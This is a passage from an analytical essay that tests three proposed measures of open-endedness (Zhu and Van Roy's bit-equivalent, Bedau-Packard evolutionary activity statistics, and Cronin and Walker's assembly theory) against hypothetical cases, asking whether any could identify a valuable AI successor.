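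With noise, the agent needs a more careful method. An agent using Thompson sampling, a standard method, makes a random guess at the environment from its current beliefs and does whatever would be best if the guess were right. In any such guess about 16% of the untested switches look good, so the agent tries to turn on infinitely many. If the designer restricts it to the first 1,000, it loses about 159 in the first round. If she restricts it permanently to the first $M$, its score can never exceed $0.69M$. Zhu and Van Roy therefore let the number of switches the agent considers grow with time, and prove that this version achieves a linear rate. They also prove that no agent can do better, because the expected reward after $t$ rounds can't exceed $t$.

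### The reward has to come from outside

The bit-equivalent comes closer to measuring value than novelty and learnability do, because it excludes useless information. The factory that copies one device could meet Hughes and colleagues' definition just by stamping each copy with a coin-toss tally. Under the bit-equivalent, the stamps bring no reward unless somebody has decided to reward them. Making the same device every day brings the same daily reward, so the factory's score doesn't grow, however useful the device is.

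But an assessor must decide which outcomes are better than others before she can calculate anything, because Zhu and Van Roy treat the reward function, along with the initial beliefs about $\theta$, as part of the environment. Suppose that the switches are possible changes to a paperclip factory and the reward is its daily output. A machine that kept finding improvements would achieve open-ended learning just as fully as one that kept finding cures for diseases.

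The definition fits the successor criterion poorly because it requires a goal set in advance, which is what Weinbaum wanted intelligence to go beyond. If a successor came to care about something new, its score would not rise, and the score would fall if the new interest distracted it from the old reward. The assessor could try to reward acquiring new goals, but she would then need a way to recognize a goal in a machine, which is the same problem she faced when choosing a loss.

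A happy society that no longer invents anything fails even under the reward most favorable to it, such as its members' average well-being each day. Its reward is constant, and a constant reward has a constant bit-equivalent. Adding a fixed amount to every reward never changes the score, since the same actions meet the raised target with the same information. A society that is always happy therefore gets no credit for being happier than one that is always miserable.

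This looks worse in Zhu and Van Roy's variant with bounded rewards. In the insatiable logistic bandit, a formula converts the sum of the switches into a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment is still open-ended. Each time the agent's reward gets ten times closer to the maximum, the guaranteed minimum for the bit-equivalent rises by 4.6 nats. They analyze a noise-free agent that tests one switch per round. By their formulas, it earns at least 0.987 per round after 100 tests and at least 0.9999 after 200. All its later discoveries together can add less than 0.0001 to the reward in any round, yet its score keeps growing linearly. If the reward stood for well-being, a society making improvements too small for anyone to notice would pass the test, while an equally happy society that had stopped improving would fail.

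The bit-equivalent measures how much information the improvements require, regardless of how much good they do. I think this is the most serious problem with using it to choose a successor.

### Mathematics and limited data

Whether the unconscious theorem-prover passes depends on how the assessor treats mathematical ignorance. The π game suggests that she could treat mathematical facts as unknown, because the student is uncertain about the digits even though they are fixed. But Arumugam and colleagues replace π with a random sequence of whole numbers when they prove their theorems. The substitution matters because mutual information measures the uncertainty of an ideal reasoner, and an ideal reasoner who knows the definition of π already knows every digit. Similarly, a theorem follows from its axioms, so proving it takes work but reveals no information in this sense.

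The assessor could give the prover a score above zero only by treating unproved statements as if they were random, like the values of the switches. The prover could then pass if its results combined to earn ever more reward, but would fail if each theorem stood alone, like the restaurants. But the reward is a number in a formula, and nobody has to receive it, so a pass would be a false positive by Faggella's flame argument, as it was with novelty and learnability.

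The assessor would also have trouble getting the data. In the insatiable bandit, she can calculate the score from the reward because she knows exactly how the environment works. She wouldn't know this about a real successor's environment, and estimating mutual information directly is hard because it is an average over all the ways the environment might have been, and she can watch the successor in only one.

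Running it in many simulated worlds would help only up to a point. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on any method that gives a lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence and without assumptions about the data. From $N$ samples, such a method will almost always report a bound of at most $2 \ln N + 5$ nats. With a million samples, it can guarantee at most about 33 nats, and guaranteeing 100 would take about $4 \times 10^{20}$ samples. If samples arrive at a steady rate, the amount she can guarantee grows logarithmically, while open-ended learning requires linear growth.

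She can avoid this limit by making assumptions about the environment. McAllester and Stratos also offer an estimator that gave realistic values for large amounts of information in their experiments, but it has no guarantee. Either way, her verdict would depend on her model of the world as well as her choice of reward.

Her model would also have to go beyond bandits, the only setting the definition covers. Zhu and Van Roy list as future work its extension to environments that change or that have states an agent can move between. A successor in control of the future would change its environment with almost everything it did.

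## Evolutionary activity statistics

The bit-equivalent requires a defined reward and a fixed environment. Biological evolution has neither, because nobody scores the organisms and they keep changing one another's surroundings. In 1992, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring evolution by how long inherited traits last. If a trait helps its bearers survive, their descendants go on carrying it, so researchers can look for useful innovations by comparing how long each one persists with how long it would have persisted by chance.

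### Counting what lasts

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, set out the version on which later researchers have built. The researcher first chooses the system's components, which are inheritable things that appear and die out, such as genes, genotypes (an organism's complete genetic makeup) or families of species. Each component $i$ has a counter, which goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists:

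$$a_i(t) = \sum_{k \le t} \Delta_i(k), \qquad \Delta_i(k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if component } i \text{ exists at step } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The counter, called the component's activity, is therefore its age. Diversity, $D(t)$, is the number of components alive at time $t$. Adding up the ages of all living components gives the total activity, and dividing that by diversity gives the mean:

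$$A_{cum}(t) = \sum_i a_i(t), \qquad \bar{A}_{cum}(t) = \frac{A_{cum}(t)}{D(t)}$$

Some components last a long time by accident. To find out how many, the researcher runs a neutral shadow, a second simulation with no natural selection. Whenever a creature dies in the real run, a randomly chosen creature dies in the shadow. Whenever one is born, a random shadow creature reproduces, with the same mutation rate. The researcher then subtracts the shadow's activity from the real run's activity. The remainder is evidence of adaptation.

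The last statistic, new activity, tracks how fast the system produces useful innovations. Young components are relatively more common in the shadow and old ones in the real run. Somewhere in between is an age that is equally common in both, and a component that gets past it has probably survived on merit. New activity adds up the ages that fall in a narrow window around this point, from $a_0$ to $a_1$, and divides by diversity:

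$$A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\ a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$$

Suppose a population starts with genotypes A and B. At step 3, B dies out and a mutant, C, takes its place. Genotypes in the shadow are replaced faster, and from step 2 onward the shadow always has one genotype of age 1 and one of age 2. No shadow genotype reaches age 3, which is the only age in the window for new activity.

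| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Age of B | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Age of C | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean activity in the shadow | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean activity minus shadow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
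| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

C appears at step 3 but doesn't add to new activity until step 5, when it reaches an age that no genotype in the shadow reached.

### Three classes, then four, then five

Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes, according to whether adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. Their definition of "unbounded" is stricter than the everyday one. A quantity qualifies only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero in the limit. Diversity that grew like the square root of time would reach 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, and would never stop growing, but it would count as bounded. (Whether a finite record can establish any of this is a separate problem.)

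The scheme soon changed. Bedau added a class when he presented it, as Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, reports, for systems that preserve old adaptations indefinitely but produce no new ones. Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, kept the original numbers but split the top class according to whether diversity, mean activity or both grow without limit. The same number can therefore mean different things in different papers:

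| Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Three-class version | Four-class version | Channon's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bounded | zero | zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bounded | zero | unbounded | no class | 2 | 1 |
| bounded | positive | bounded | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| unbounded | positive | bounded | 3 | 4 | 3a |
| bounded | positive | unbounded | no class | no class | 3b |
| unbounded | positive | unbounded | no class | 4 | 3c |

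### Life on Earth against the simulations

The main early finding was a gap between the biosphere and every simulation Bedau's group tested. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, used two records of fossil families since the Cambrian, one covering 7,111 families of all kinds and the other 3,358 marine animal families. Diversity and total activity rose faster than linearly. Mean activity rose until the Permian and then leveled off.

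They compared this with two simple simulations, and neither showed long-term growth. In Evita, short programs copy themselves on a grid, and the only way to do better is to copy faster. Most of the improvement came at the beginning. In Bugs, agents live on three-by-three patches of food and hop around a fixed loop of squares. A longer loop can feed more agents, but the size of the patch limits a loop to nine stops. Once the agents had found good strategies, they drifted among variants that worked equally well.

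In 1998 the group tested Echo, John Holland's richer model, in which agents fight, trade and mate. They varied the mutation rate, the chance that agents interact and a tax on resources. With almost no mutation, or almost constant mutation, Echo did no better than its shadow. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and a fairly high tax, it kept producing useful innovations, but its diversity always stayed bounded. Only the fossil families reached the top class. According to Standish, Bedau also applied the statistics to Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, and it didn't reach the top class either.

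Bedau and colleagues suspect that living things keep creating niches for other living things, and that this did not happen in the simulations. This is plausible, but the comparison was not entirely fair. Echo's genotypes had to outlast those in a neutral shadow model to count toward new activity, whereas the fossil families had no shadow. Bedau and colleagues argued that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before it left a fossil, so appearing in the record was good evidence of adaptation. They therefore counted every new family toward new activity.

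Diversity is the statistic that separated Echo from the biosphere, but it is also the least informative about adaptation. Echo's shadow often had *more* genotypes than Echo, because random selection doesn't weed out the bad ones. Growing diversity may therefore have causes other than selection. Bedau and colleagues mention that recent fossils available for study outnumber old ones. Standish suggests continental drift as another cause. If the number of species on a landmass grows with its area to the power 0.3, then splitting one supercontinent into six equal, isolated continents multiplies the number of species by $6^{0.7}$, or about 3.5. He thought this could account for a significant part of the growth since the Permian. But when he later varied migration between regions in his model, diversity did not respond as he expected.

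### Two simulations that passed

That model, Ecolab, is a set of equations for an ecosystem. Each species is a short list of numbers, including its population size, growth rate and effects on other species, and mutation adds new species that resemble their parents. Standish first found bounded diversity at every mutation rate. The ecosystem stabilized and its species aged when there was too little mutation, while species disappeared before they could build up activity when there was too much. At rates in between, new species established themselves about as fast as old ones died out.

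Standish traced the limit on Ecolab's diversity to its food web. More species can coexist in the model only if a smaller share of them interact, but new species were as likely to gain links as to lose them. In *Diversity Evolution* (2002), he changed the mutation rule so that new species usually had fewer links than their parents. In a typical run, diversity then grew without apparent limit, which put Ecolab in the same class as the biosphere. A test that does not distinguish life on Earth from a numerical model of species populations will not identify a valuable successor.

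The other claim concerns Geb, Alastair Channon's world of up to 400 agents on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent has an evolved neural network and can turn, move forward, and mate with or kill the agent in front of it. In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon claimed that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to show unbounded evolutionary activity. In a typical run of six million time steps, mean activity climbed far above the shadow's and new activity stayed positive. He rejected a rival claim by Maley, partly because one of Maley's models showed less new activity than its shadow and another showed lower mean activity.

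The components in Geb were parts of the genetic rules that build the neural networks. Channon limited the size of the networks and the population, which bounded diversity, so Geb could pass only by showing unbounded mean activity. Bedau and colleagues had seen systems that appeared to combine bounded diversity with unbounded mean activity, but reported that these always fell into one of the original three classes once they were run long enough and properly compared with a shadow.

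Channon raised two objections to his own result. First, one immortal component can distort the mean. If there are 50 components and one never dies out, it adds 1/50 to the mean at every step, however short-lived the other 49 are. He recommended the median instead, but the median appeared to be bounded once he subtracted the shadow's. His second and greater worry was that the shadow drifts. After millions of steps of random selection, its genes no longer resemble those in the real run, so the shadow is no longer a test of what chance would do to the real genes. In 2001 he judged the result inconclusive.

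His 2006 paper repairs both problems. After each count, every thousand steps, the computer resets the shadow to an exact copy of the real population and lets it run under random selection until the next count. A component gains a point if it survives in the real run but not in the shadow, loses a point if the reverse happens, and otherwise stays where it is:

$$\Delta^N_i(t) = \Delta^R_i(t) - \Delta^S_i(t)$$

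$R$ stands for the real run, $S$ for the shadow and $N$ for the corrected result. A useless component is as likely to gain points as to lose them, so the size of the lowest score is a rough limit on what chance can produce. No component in Channon's 20 runs fell as low as −30, so he treated a score of +30 as evidence of adaptation. By this standard, median activity was unbounded in a typical run and new activity stayed positive. Five of the 20 runs failed, three because the population effectively died out and two because the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon attributed such failures to the small population. He also wrote that no other autonomous artificial system had passed even the original test, although Standish had already reported his result for Ecolab.

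In every run, the first dominant species in Geb consisted of agents that turned in circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. Later agents were mostly too complicated for Channon to understand. An advantage of the method is that an assessor can count a successor's innovations without following them, whereas Hughes and colleagues' observer must follow them. But she can also confirm endless innovation without any idea of what the innovations are.

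### A list that passes the revised test

Channon cites Stout and Spector, who tried and failed to design lifeless systems that would pass the evolutionary activity test. With simple fitness rules, they found a trade-off between producing new components and keeping old ones. But a program can do both by keeping one set of components while producing others.

A program could store 21 files, keeping eleven permanently and replacing each of the other ten after a hundred counts. Between counts, it creates 50 junk files and deletes them all. In the shadow run, the 50 deletions fall on random files, so any given stored file has about a 70% chance of being deleted. In the real run the file survives, so it gains about 0.7 points of activity per count. The median file is always one of the eleven permanent ones, so median activity grows forever. Each replacement file lasts long enough to gain about 70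 points, well above Channon's threshold for Geb, so new activity never stops.

The statistics don't depend on whether the files are useful. The comparison with the neutral shadow shows that survival isn't random, which is also true when a program protects a fixed list of files. An assessor who inspected the program would see the list at once, but she might miss it in a successor far too complicated for her to follow.

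### What to count in a culture or a population of AIs

The assessor first has to choose which components to count, and the choice can change the verdict. Bedau and colleagues note that one system could fall into different classes at the level of genes and at the level of bodies. Channon initially counted whole genetic rules, but many mutations changed a rule without affecting the agent, and each one ended a count that should have continued. He therefore switched to counting only the parts of the rules that mutations were likely to damage.

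A choice of components can also miss new *kinds* of component, which Bedau and colleagues call the emergence problem. They expect major changes to show up indirectly. For example, the origin of multicellular life would show up in a count of cell types. This may be enough for biology, but a successor could be valuable because it came to care about something that nobody had thought to count.

Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) recommended the test for culture in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*. They consider it the best available method for recognizing unbounded evolution, although few researchers use it. They want it to distinguish "wide" from "tall" change. A people who invent spears, traps and poison for catching fish have widened their culture. If they add a sharp point to a stick, then a stone tip, then a throwing device, they have made one tradition taller. The current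 statistics count both as new activity.

Borg and colleagues propose this work but don't calculate the statistics. They describe mean activity as the number of traits observed to date divided by current diversity, which differs from the 1998 formula. In the worked example, their version would give 1.5 at step 5 instead of 4. The shadow, which has had six genotypes by then, would score 3. As worded, the statistic would rank random turnover above adaptation.

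A cultural shadow is also hard to build. The computer that runs Geb records every birth, death and parent, but somebody may learn a recipe from a dozen people, combine their versions and abandon it a year later. Borg and colleagues themselves list an unlimited number of cultural "parents" and change within a lifetime among the differences between culture and genes. Without a record of who copied what, a shadow has no births and deaths to imitate. (Assembly theory tries to avoid this by inferring selection from the objects themselves.)

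Populations of AI agents would come closer to a successor, but nobody appears to have published activity statistics for agents based on large language models in 2025 or 2026. The nearest work is *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Its agents gather energy, reproduce, die and leave behind written artifacts that others can use and modify. They developed cooperative norms, divided their labor and tried to set up governance, and some of their artifacts formed branching lineages. The paper notes that most definitions of open-endedness require someone to specify the entities in advance, but open-ended systems produce unexpected kinds of novelty. It therefore uses an "AI Anthropologist", a language-model observer that analyzes the records without intervening. This avoids choosing components, but the result depends on what the observer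 notices.

Activity statistics would be hard to add to *TerraLingua* because a suitable shadow would be hard to build. The artifacts outlast their makers by design, so counting an artifact as active whenever it exists would credit notes that nobody reads. Counting use would be better, but a shadow in which agents chose artifacts at random would also change what they wrote next. Language models also bring a lot of human culture from their training. If agents keep taking turns because their training data is full of turn-taking, a shadow made of bare labels would lose that habit, and its persistence in the real run would look like adaptation to the simulated world.

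### Devices, lemmas and songs

The factory that copies one device forever scores zero. It has one component, which the shadow also keeps, so subtracting the shadow's activity leaves nothing, as in Echo without mutation. Coin-toss stamps, which made the factory open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition, don't raise the score because no stamp lasts longer than it would by chance.

The unconscious theorem-prover's score depends on which theorems the assessor counts as alive. If every recorded theorem counts, none ever dies, so the shadow has no deaths to copy and the prover also scores zero. Channon counts only components that are in use. Under that rule, a lemma (a minor result that helps prove others) survives as long as new proofs rely on it, so useful lemmas would outlast those in the shadow.

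Even so, the prover could fail because new activity is divided by diversity. Suppose it finds ten useful lemmas a day and never abandons one. The day's new lemmas make up 1% of its stock on day 100 and 0.01% on day 10,000, so new activity falls toward zero. Channon's version then places the prover in class 1, with systems that have no evolutionary activity. To pass without abandoning anything, the prover would have to enlarge its stock by a steady percentage every day, which is an odd requirement for a mathematician, conscious or not. If it did pass, it would be another false positive under the flame argument.

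The happy society that no longer invents anything does slightly better here than under the other measures. Its members keep singing the songs they love, while random copying would gradually lose some of them, so its mean activity rises above the shadow's and keeps rising. Because it has no new songs, it falls into the class that Bedau added, which Standish labels "unbounded, uncreative". It fails the test, as it should under the successor criterion, but it gets some credit for keeping its songs. A miserable society that kept its songs would get the same credit.

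### Persistence and worth

In this literature, a trait is "adaptive" if it helps its own lineage persist. Suppose a hospital relies on one antibiotic, and a bacterium acquires a gene that lets it survive the drug. The components are the genes of the hospital's bacteria. In the shadow, bacteria die at random, and a gene that starts in a single cell will probably disappear within a few generations. In the hospital, the gene persists for years because the drug kills the bacteria that lack it, so it scores far above the shadow. Each time the doctors switch drugs and the bacteria become resistant to the new one, new activity rises.

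Evolutionary activity statistics computed for resistant bacteria in a hospital leave out the patients, who have the most at stake. If doctors eliminated the bacteria, everyone in the hospital would benefit, but diversity and total activity would both fall. The statistics work correctly here, since resistance is an adaptation, but they don't measure whether an adaptation is good for anyone.

An advocate could reply that in culture people do the selecting, so a lasting song or a new style of music is evidence that somebody enjoys it. But people also keep smoking cigarettes they wish they could give up, and a language can die out although its last speakers love it. In a successor made of machines, the selector might be an agent that cares about what it keeps, or a routine that deletes old files to save space. Activity statistics don't record which it was, so the assessor would have to find out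 by other means.

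## Assembly index and copy number

Evolutionary activity statistics depend on a record of what lived and died, which nobody keeps for most of the things a civilization makes. Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, and Sara Walker, who studies the origin of life at Arizona State University, look for traces of selection in the objects that exist now. Their approach, assembly theory, combines the number of steps it takes to build an object with the number of copies that exist. So far it has mainly been used in the search for alien life.

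### Counting joins

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joins that can build it from basic parts, if the builder can reuse anything already made. With letters as the parts, ABRACADABRA takes seven joins:

1. A + B = AB
2. AB + R = ABR
3. ABR + A = ABRA
4. ABRA + C = ABRAC
5. ABRAC + A = ABRACA
6. ABRACA + D = ABRACAD
7. ABRACAD + ABRA = ABRACADABRA

ABRACADABRA has eleven letters, so adding them one at a time would take ten joins. Reusing ABRA saves three joins, which gives the shortest route and an assembly index of 7. A row of 1,024 As has an index of only 10, because each join can double the row.

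For a molecule, the basic parts are chemical bonds. The amino acid tryptophan has an index of 12, ATP (which carries energy in cells) has 21, and Taxol, a cancer drug found in yew bark, has 23. Vimal, Parzych and colleagues (2025), in *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices*, require the intermediate pieces to obey the rules of bonding, but a chemist need not be able to make them. The index is a minimum number of steps and doesn't describe how the object actually formed, which may have taken more steps.

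### Why copies count as evidence

An object's copy number is the number of identical copies of it in a sample. A single complicated object could have formed by chance, but if there are thousands of copies, something probably keeps making them.

Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, support this with a simple model. Suppose that each structure can turn into $b$ others at every step, and that chemistry without life explores all the branches equally. A sample of $N_T$ molecules gets spread over a rapidly growing number of kinds, so the expected number of copies of any one kind after $d$ steps is

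$$\langle n(d) \rangle = \frac{N_T}{(1+b)^{d+1}}$$

With $b$ set to 12, every extra step divides the expected number of copies by 13. In a sample of $10^{20}$ molecules, a molecule that takes 13 steps should occur about 25,000 times, and one that takes 14 steps about 2,000 times. One that takes 20 steps should occur once in about 2,500 such samples. Anyone who finds 10,000 copies of it can conclude that the branches were not explored equally, and that something favored the branch leading to this molecule.

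Cronin and Walker chose the value 12 to fit an earlier laboratory finding that no molecule with an assembly index above about 13 appeared in lifeless samples, so the model doesn't independently predict that finding. The claim that each extra step makes a molecule exponentially less likely to form without life is a conjecture, according to Slocombe and Walker's *Measuring Molecular Complexity*.

Real chemistry also favors some reactions heavily. Cronin and Walker leave this bias out because including it would require assumptions about the environment, and they point out that a threshold will exist wherever the possibilities multiply this fast. That is true, but a strong bias could move the threshold a long way. They also use "selection" for any process that reduces a set of options to those that persist, which includes both natural selection and a chemist following a recipe.

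Abhishek Sharma, Cronin, Walker and others combined the two quantities in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, gives their equation, which written out in full is

$$A = \frac{(n_1 - 1)\,e^{a_1} + (n_2 - 1)\,e^{a_2} + \dots + (n_N - 1)\,e^{a_N}}{N_T}$$

where $a_i$ is the assembly index of the $i$th kind of object, $n_i$ is its copy number, $N$ is the number of kinds and $N_T$ is the total number of objects. Suppose a sample has three copies of an object with index 2 and a single object with index 5. The three copies contribute $e^2 \times 2/4$, or about 3.7. The single object contributes nothing, because its copy number minus one is zero.

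### Looking for life

In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) used the index to build a test for life. They calculated it for several million molecules and showed that a mass spectrometer can estimate it. The instrument breaks molecules apart and records the fragments as peaks. A molecule built from many different pieces gives more distinct peaks than one made of repeated pieces.

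They then tested living material, meteorites, simple chemical mixtures and samples whose origin they did not know. Only samples from living things or human technology contained molecules with an index above 15. They didn't need to measure copy number separately, since the instrument detects a molecule only if at least about 10,000 copies are present.

This is the best evidence for assembly theory, and it covers only organic molecules examined with one kind of instrument. Later work has also estimated the index using infrared and nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, use machine learning to infer the index from spectra without knowing the molecules' structures. They note that careful calibration and standard instrument settings would make the predictions more reliable.

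### Longer objects and other materials

An assessor testing a successor would probably have to calculate the index, because no instrument can measure it for products such as theorems, as spectrometers can for molecules. The calculation has become much faster for small molecules. The open program that Vimal and colleagues released found the exact indices of 55 natural products in 13 seconds, while an earlier program took about an hour and a half.

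The index is harder to compute for long objects. Masierak proved in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) that deciding whether a string's index is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method always gives the answer quickly for long strings. In *Assembly Spaces*, Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran a leading exact program on random strings written with four characters. For strings of 54 characters, several times shorter than a typical paragraph, half of the calculations had not finished after 100 seconds.

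Siebert and colleagues also offer fast estimates of the index. Repeatedly replacing the most common pair of neighboring symbols with a new symbol gives an upper bound, and a data-compression method gives a lower bound. Both bounds were close to the true value for the random strings they tried. But they warn that such bounds are poor for molecules with many branches, and that a lower bound could put an object on the wrong side of the threshold.

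The assessor must also choose the basic parts. "To be or not to be" takes four joins if the parts are words and nine if they are letters (ignoring spaces). In chemistry the choice is fairly natural because molecules break at their bonds. The parts of a strategy or a scientific theory are much less obvious, and if a successor invented a new kind of object, somebody would have to choose its parts afterward.

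The threshold doesn't carry over from one material to another either. For a crystal, researchers add the index of the unit cell, the pattern that repeats, to the index of the cells' arrangement. In a database of about 4,300 mineral structures, some unit cells have an index above 15. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen and colleagues found that molecule-like groups of atoms that form in water without life reach an index of 21 in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite. They argued that this defeats the test for life.

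Walker, Cronin and others replied that Marshall and colleagues had established the threshold for organic molecules in a mass spectrometer, and that nobody can measure the index and copy number of a single unit cell in the same way. This is a reasonable defense of the 2021 experiment, but it gives up the idea that a high index is a sign of life in any material, and researchers must find a new threshold for each material. Siebert and colleagues say no one has yet confirmed a threshold for minerals or for planetary atmospheres, where the proposal is to estimate an index for the whole mixture of gases.

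Marshall and colleagues could find a threshold because they had lifeless samples for comparison. No existing computer programs or theorems formed without selection. An assessor could generate random ones, but even a dull program that works would look selected beside them.

### Is it a compression method?

Hector Zenil and colleagues argue that assembly theory is an old idea under a new name. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) show that the index equals the size of the smallest grammar, or list of replacement rules, that generates an object. For ABRACADABRA, one rule lets X stand for AB, the next lets Y stand for X followed by R, and so on, with one rule for each join. Finding a short list of such rules is a standard way to compress text.

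Both sides now accept this correspondence for strings. Masierak's proof depends on it, and Siebert and colleagues use it to borrow their fast estimates from compression research. The two sides disagree about how much follows from it. Abrahão and colleagues place the index in the Lempel-Ziv (LZ) family of compression methods, which includes the one used in ZIP files, and conclude that it is equivalent to Shannon entropy, the average information per symbol from a random source.

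Christopher Kempes, Walker, Cronin and others replied that the index is very hard to compute, whereas LZ methods are fast, and gave examples where the two differ. Strings with the same letter entropy can also have different indices. ABABABAB has an index of 3, but every other arrangement of four As and four Bs except BABABABA has an index of at least 4. Zenil's group can answer that their claim concerns long strings, where these differences become relatively small.

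Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy*, make that case with experiments. In one example from Kempes and colleagues, which used strings of 15 characters, the correlation between the index and the output of LZW, a popular LZ method, was only 0.25. Ozelim and colleagues extended the experiment to strings of up to 100 characters and found a correlation of 1.00. The results are compatible because any two measures of size correlate closely when some objects are short and others are long, even if they correlate weakly among objects of the same length.

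Ozelim and colleagues' results on molecules are harder to dismiss. They found a correlation of 0.95 between the index and the length of a molecule's name in a standard chemical notation. They say that a cutoff at about 100 characters separates the living and lifeless samples of 2021 much as the index does. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues had already found a correlation of 0.874 between the index and LZW in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (2024).

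They also report that LZW sorted Marshall and colleagues' samples better than the index did, sometimes perfectly. With only 30 samples and flexible machine-learning methods, a perfect result is weak evidence. But Marshall and colleagues did not compare the index with simpler measures. Until somebody does so on a large new set of molecules, it will remain unclear whether the index detects anything about life other than that living things make bigger molecules.

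Abrahão and colleagues also accuse the 2023 paper of circular reasoning. Sharma and colleagues compared strings combined at random with strings combined selectively, and took the difference as evidence of selection, though they had built the selection into the comparison. The comparison shows that the measure responds to selection, which is a fair thing to check, but it can't show that selection works this way in nature.

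Cronin and Walker defend the index mainly by arguing that it describes physical steps and that instruments can measure it. Siebert and colleagues likewise contrast it with the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. This defense is much weaker for a successor's theorems, songs and software, because these are strings of symbols. A spectrometer can't measure them, and the index of each string is the size of the smallest grammar that generates it.

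### A million objects

Imagine four successors that have each made a million objects, all with an assembly index of 20. They differ only in how many kinds of object there are. The table uses the 2023 equation and the version that Cronin and Walker published in January 2026, which replaces $n_i - 1$ with $n_i$ but leaves out every kind with only one copy. (It also includes a constant, set here to 1.)

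| What the successor made | Score, 2023 equation | Score, 2026 equation |
|---|---|---|
| One kind, a million copies | 485.2 million | 485.2 million |
| A thousand kinds, a thousand copies each | 484.7 million | 485.2 million |
| Half a million kinds, two copies each | 242.6 million | 485.2 million |
| A million kinds, one copy each | 0 | 0 |

If all the objects have the same index $a$, the 2023 equation simplifies to $e^a(1 - K/N_T)$, where $K$ is the number of kinds, so every new kind lowers the score. In the 2026 version, variety makes no difference except that a unique object adds nothing to the score. Under both versions, a successor that makes a million different things, one of each, gets the lowest possible score.

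Discounting unique objects is sensible in a test for life, where a unique molecule could be an accident. It is backwards for the successor criterion, which rewards expansion. A defender could reply that unique things usually share parts that exist in many copies, as a million different novels share words. Siebert and colleagues define a joint assembly index, the fewest joins needed to build a whole set of objects. For a million novels, it would be far smaller than the sum of their separate indices. That difference might reveal selection among unique objects, but the equation doesn't use the joint index.

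The assessor could also track the score over time. The score is a kind of average of $e^a$, so it can never exceed the value of $e^a$ for the most complex object, and it can grow without limit only if the objects keep getting more complex. If a poet published a new haiku every day, in an edition of a thousand, her score would level off however original the poems were, because a haiku's short length limits its index.

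A printer could produce two copies of a new random string every day, each string longer than the last. A random string contains little to reuse, so its assembly index tends to rise with its length, and the printer's score would keep rising forever. The score correctly indicates that something makes exact copies, but a photocopier also does that. Copying was good evidence in chemistry because complex molecules are hard to copy, but a successor could easily get a high score by copying files, which takes almost no effort.

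### Agency and open-ended behavior

Cronin and Walker claim that assembly can do more than detect past selection. In the January 2026 paper, they write that systems above a critical threshold should have properties associated with life and intelligence, including "potential for agential and open-ended behaviour." If they were right, a high score would be some evidence that a successor could keep inventing.

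The claim is only that whole systems have the *potential* for such behavior. Cronin and Walker also describe a mechanism, which they call a ratchet. A new object usually disappears without consequences. If it lasts long enough to be reused, it becomes a part from which further objects can be made, and those can make others possible. If it doesn't last, the whole sequence of steps that led to it has to happen again before it can reappear. The ratchet can also run backward, because when an object goes extinct, whatever depended on it can no longer be made.

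This is a plausible account of how invention builds on itself, and it suggests measuring whether the most complex objects that exist in several copies become more complex over time. But the paper doesn't report an experiment in which systems with higher scores showed more agency or went on inventing for longer. Yew trees contain plenty of Taxol, a complex molecule, but that isn't a reason to put them in charge of the future.

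Assembly theory itself raises another difficulty. Its proponents hold that existing objects record the past but that the future is open, so no computation can determine in advance which new objects will arise. They write that the assembly index "does not predict which objects will appear." On that view, an assessor who measured everything a successor had made would learn about past selection but couldn't conclude that invention would continue.

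An observer might not learn from an object's assembly index whose selection produced it. Cronin and Walker observe that a pencil looks simple but requires an industry spread over several continents. An AI successor's code, chips and first products would likewise have high indices because people had designed them, so it would score well on the day it was switched on.

The score also doesn't depend on what the objects are for. A million land mines would score the same as a million sewing machines if their assembly indices were equal. According to *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024), assembly theory can show that selection shaped a set of objects, but it doesn't model the differences in function on which selection might act.

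### Full marks for the factory

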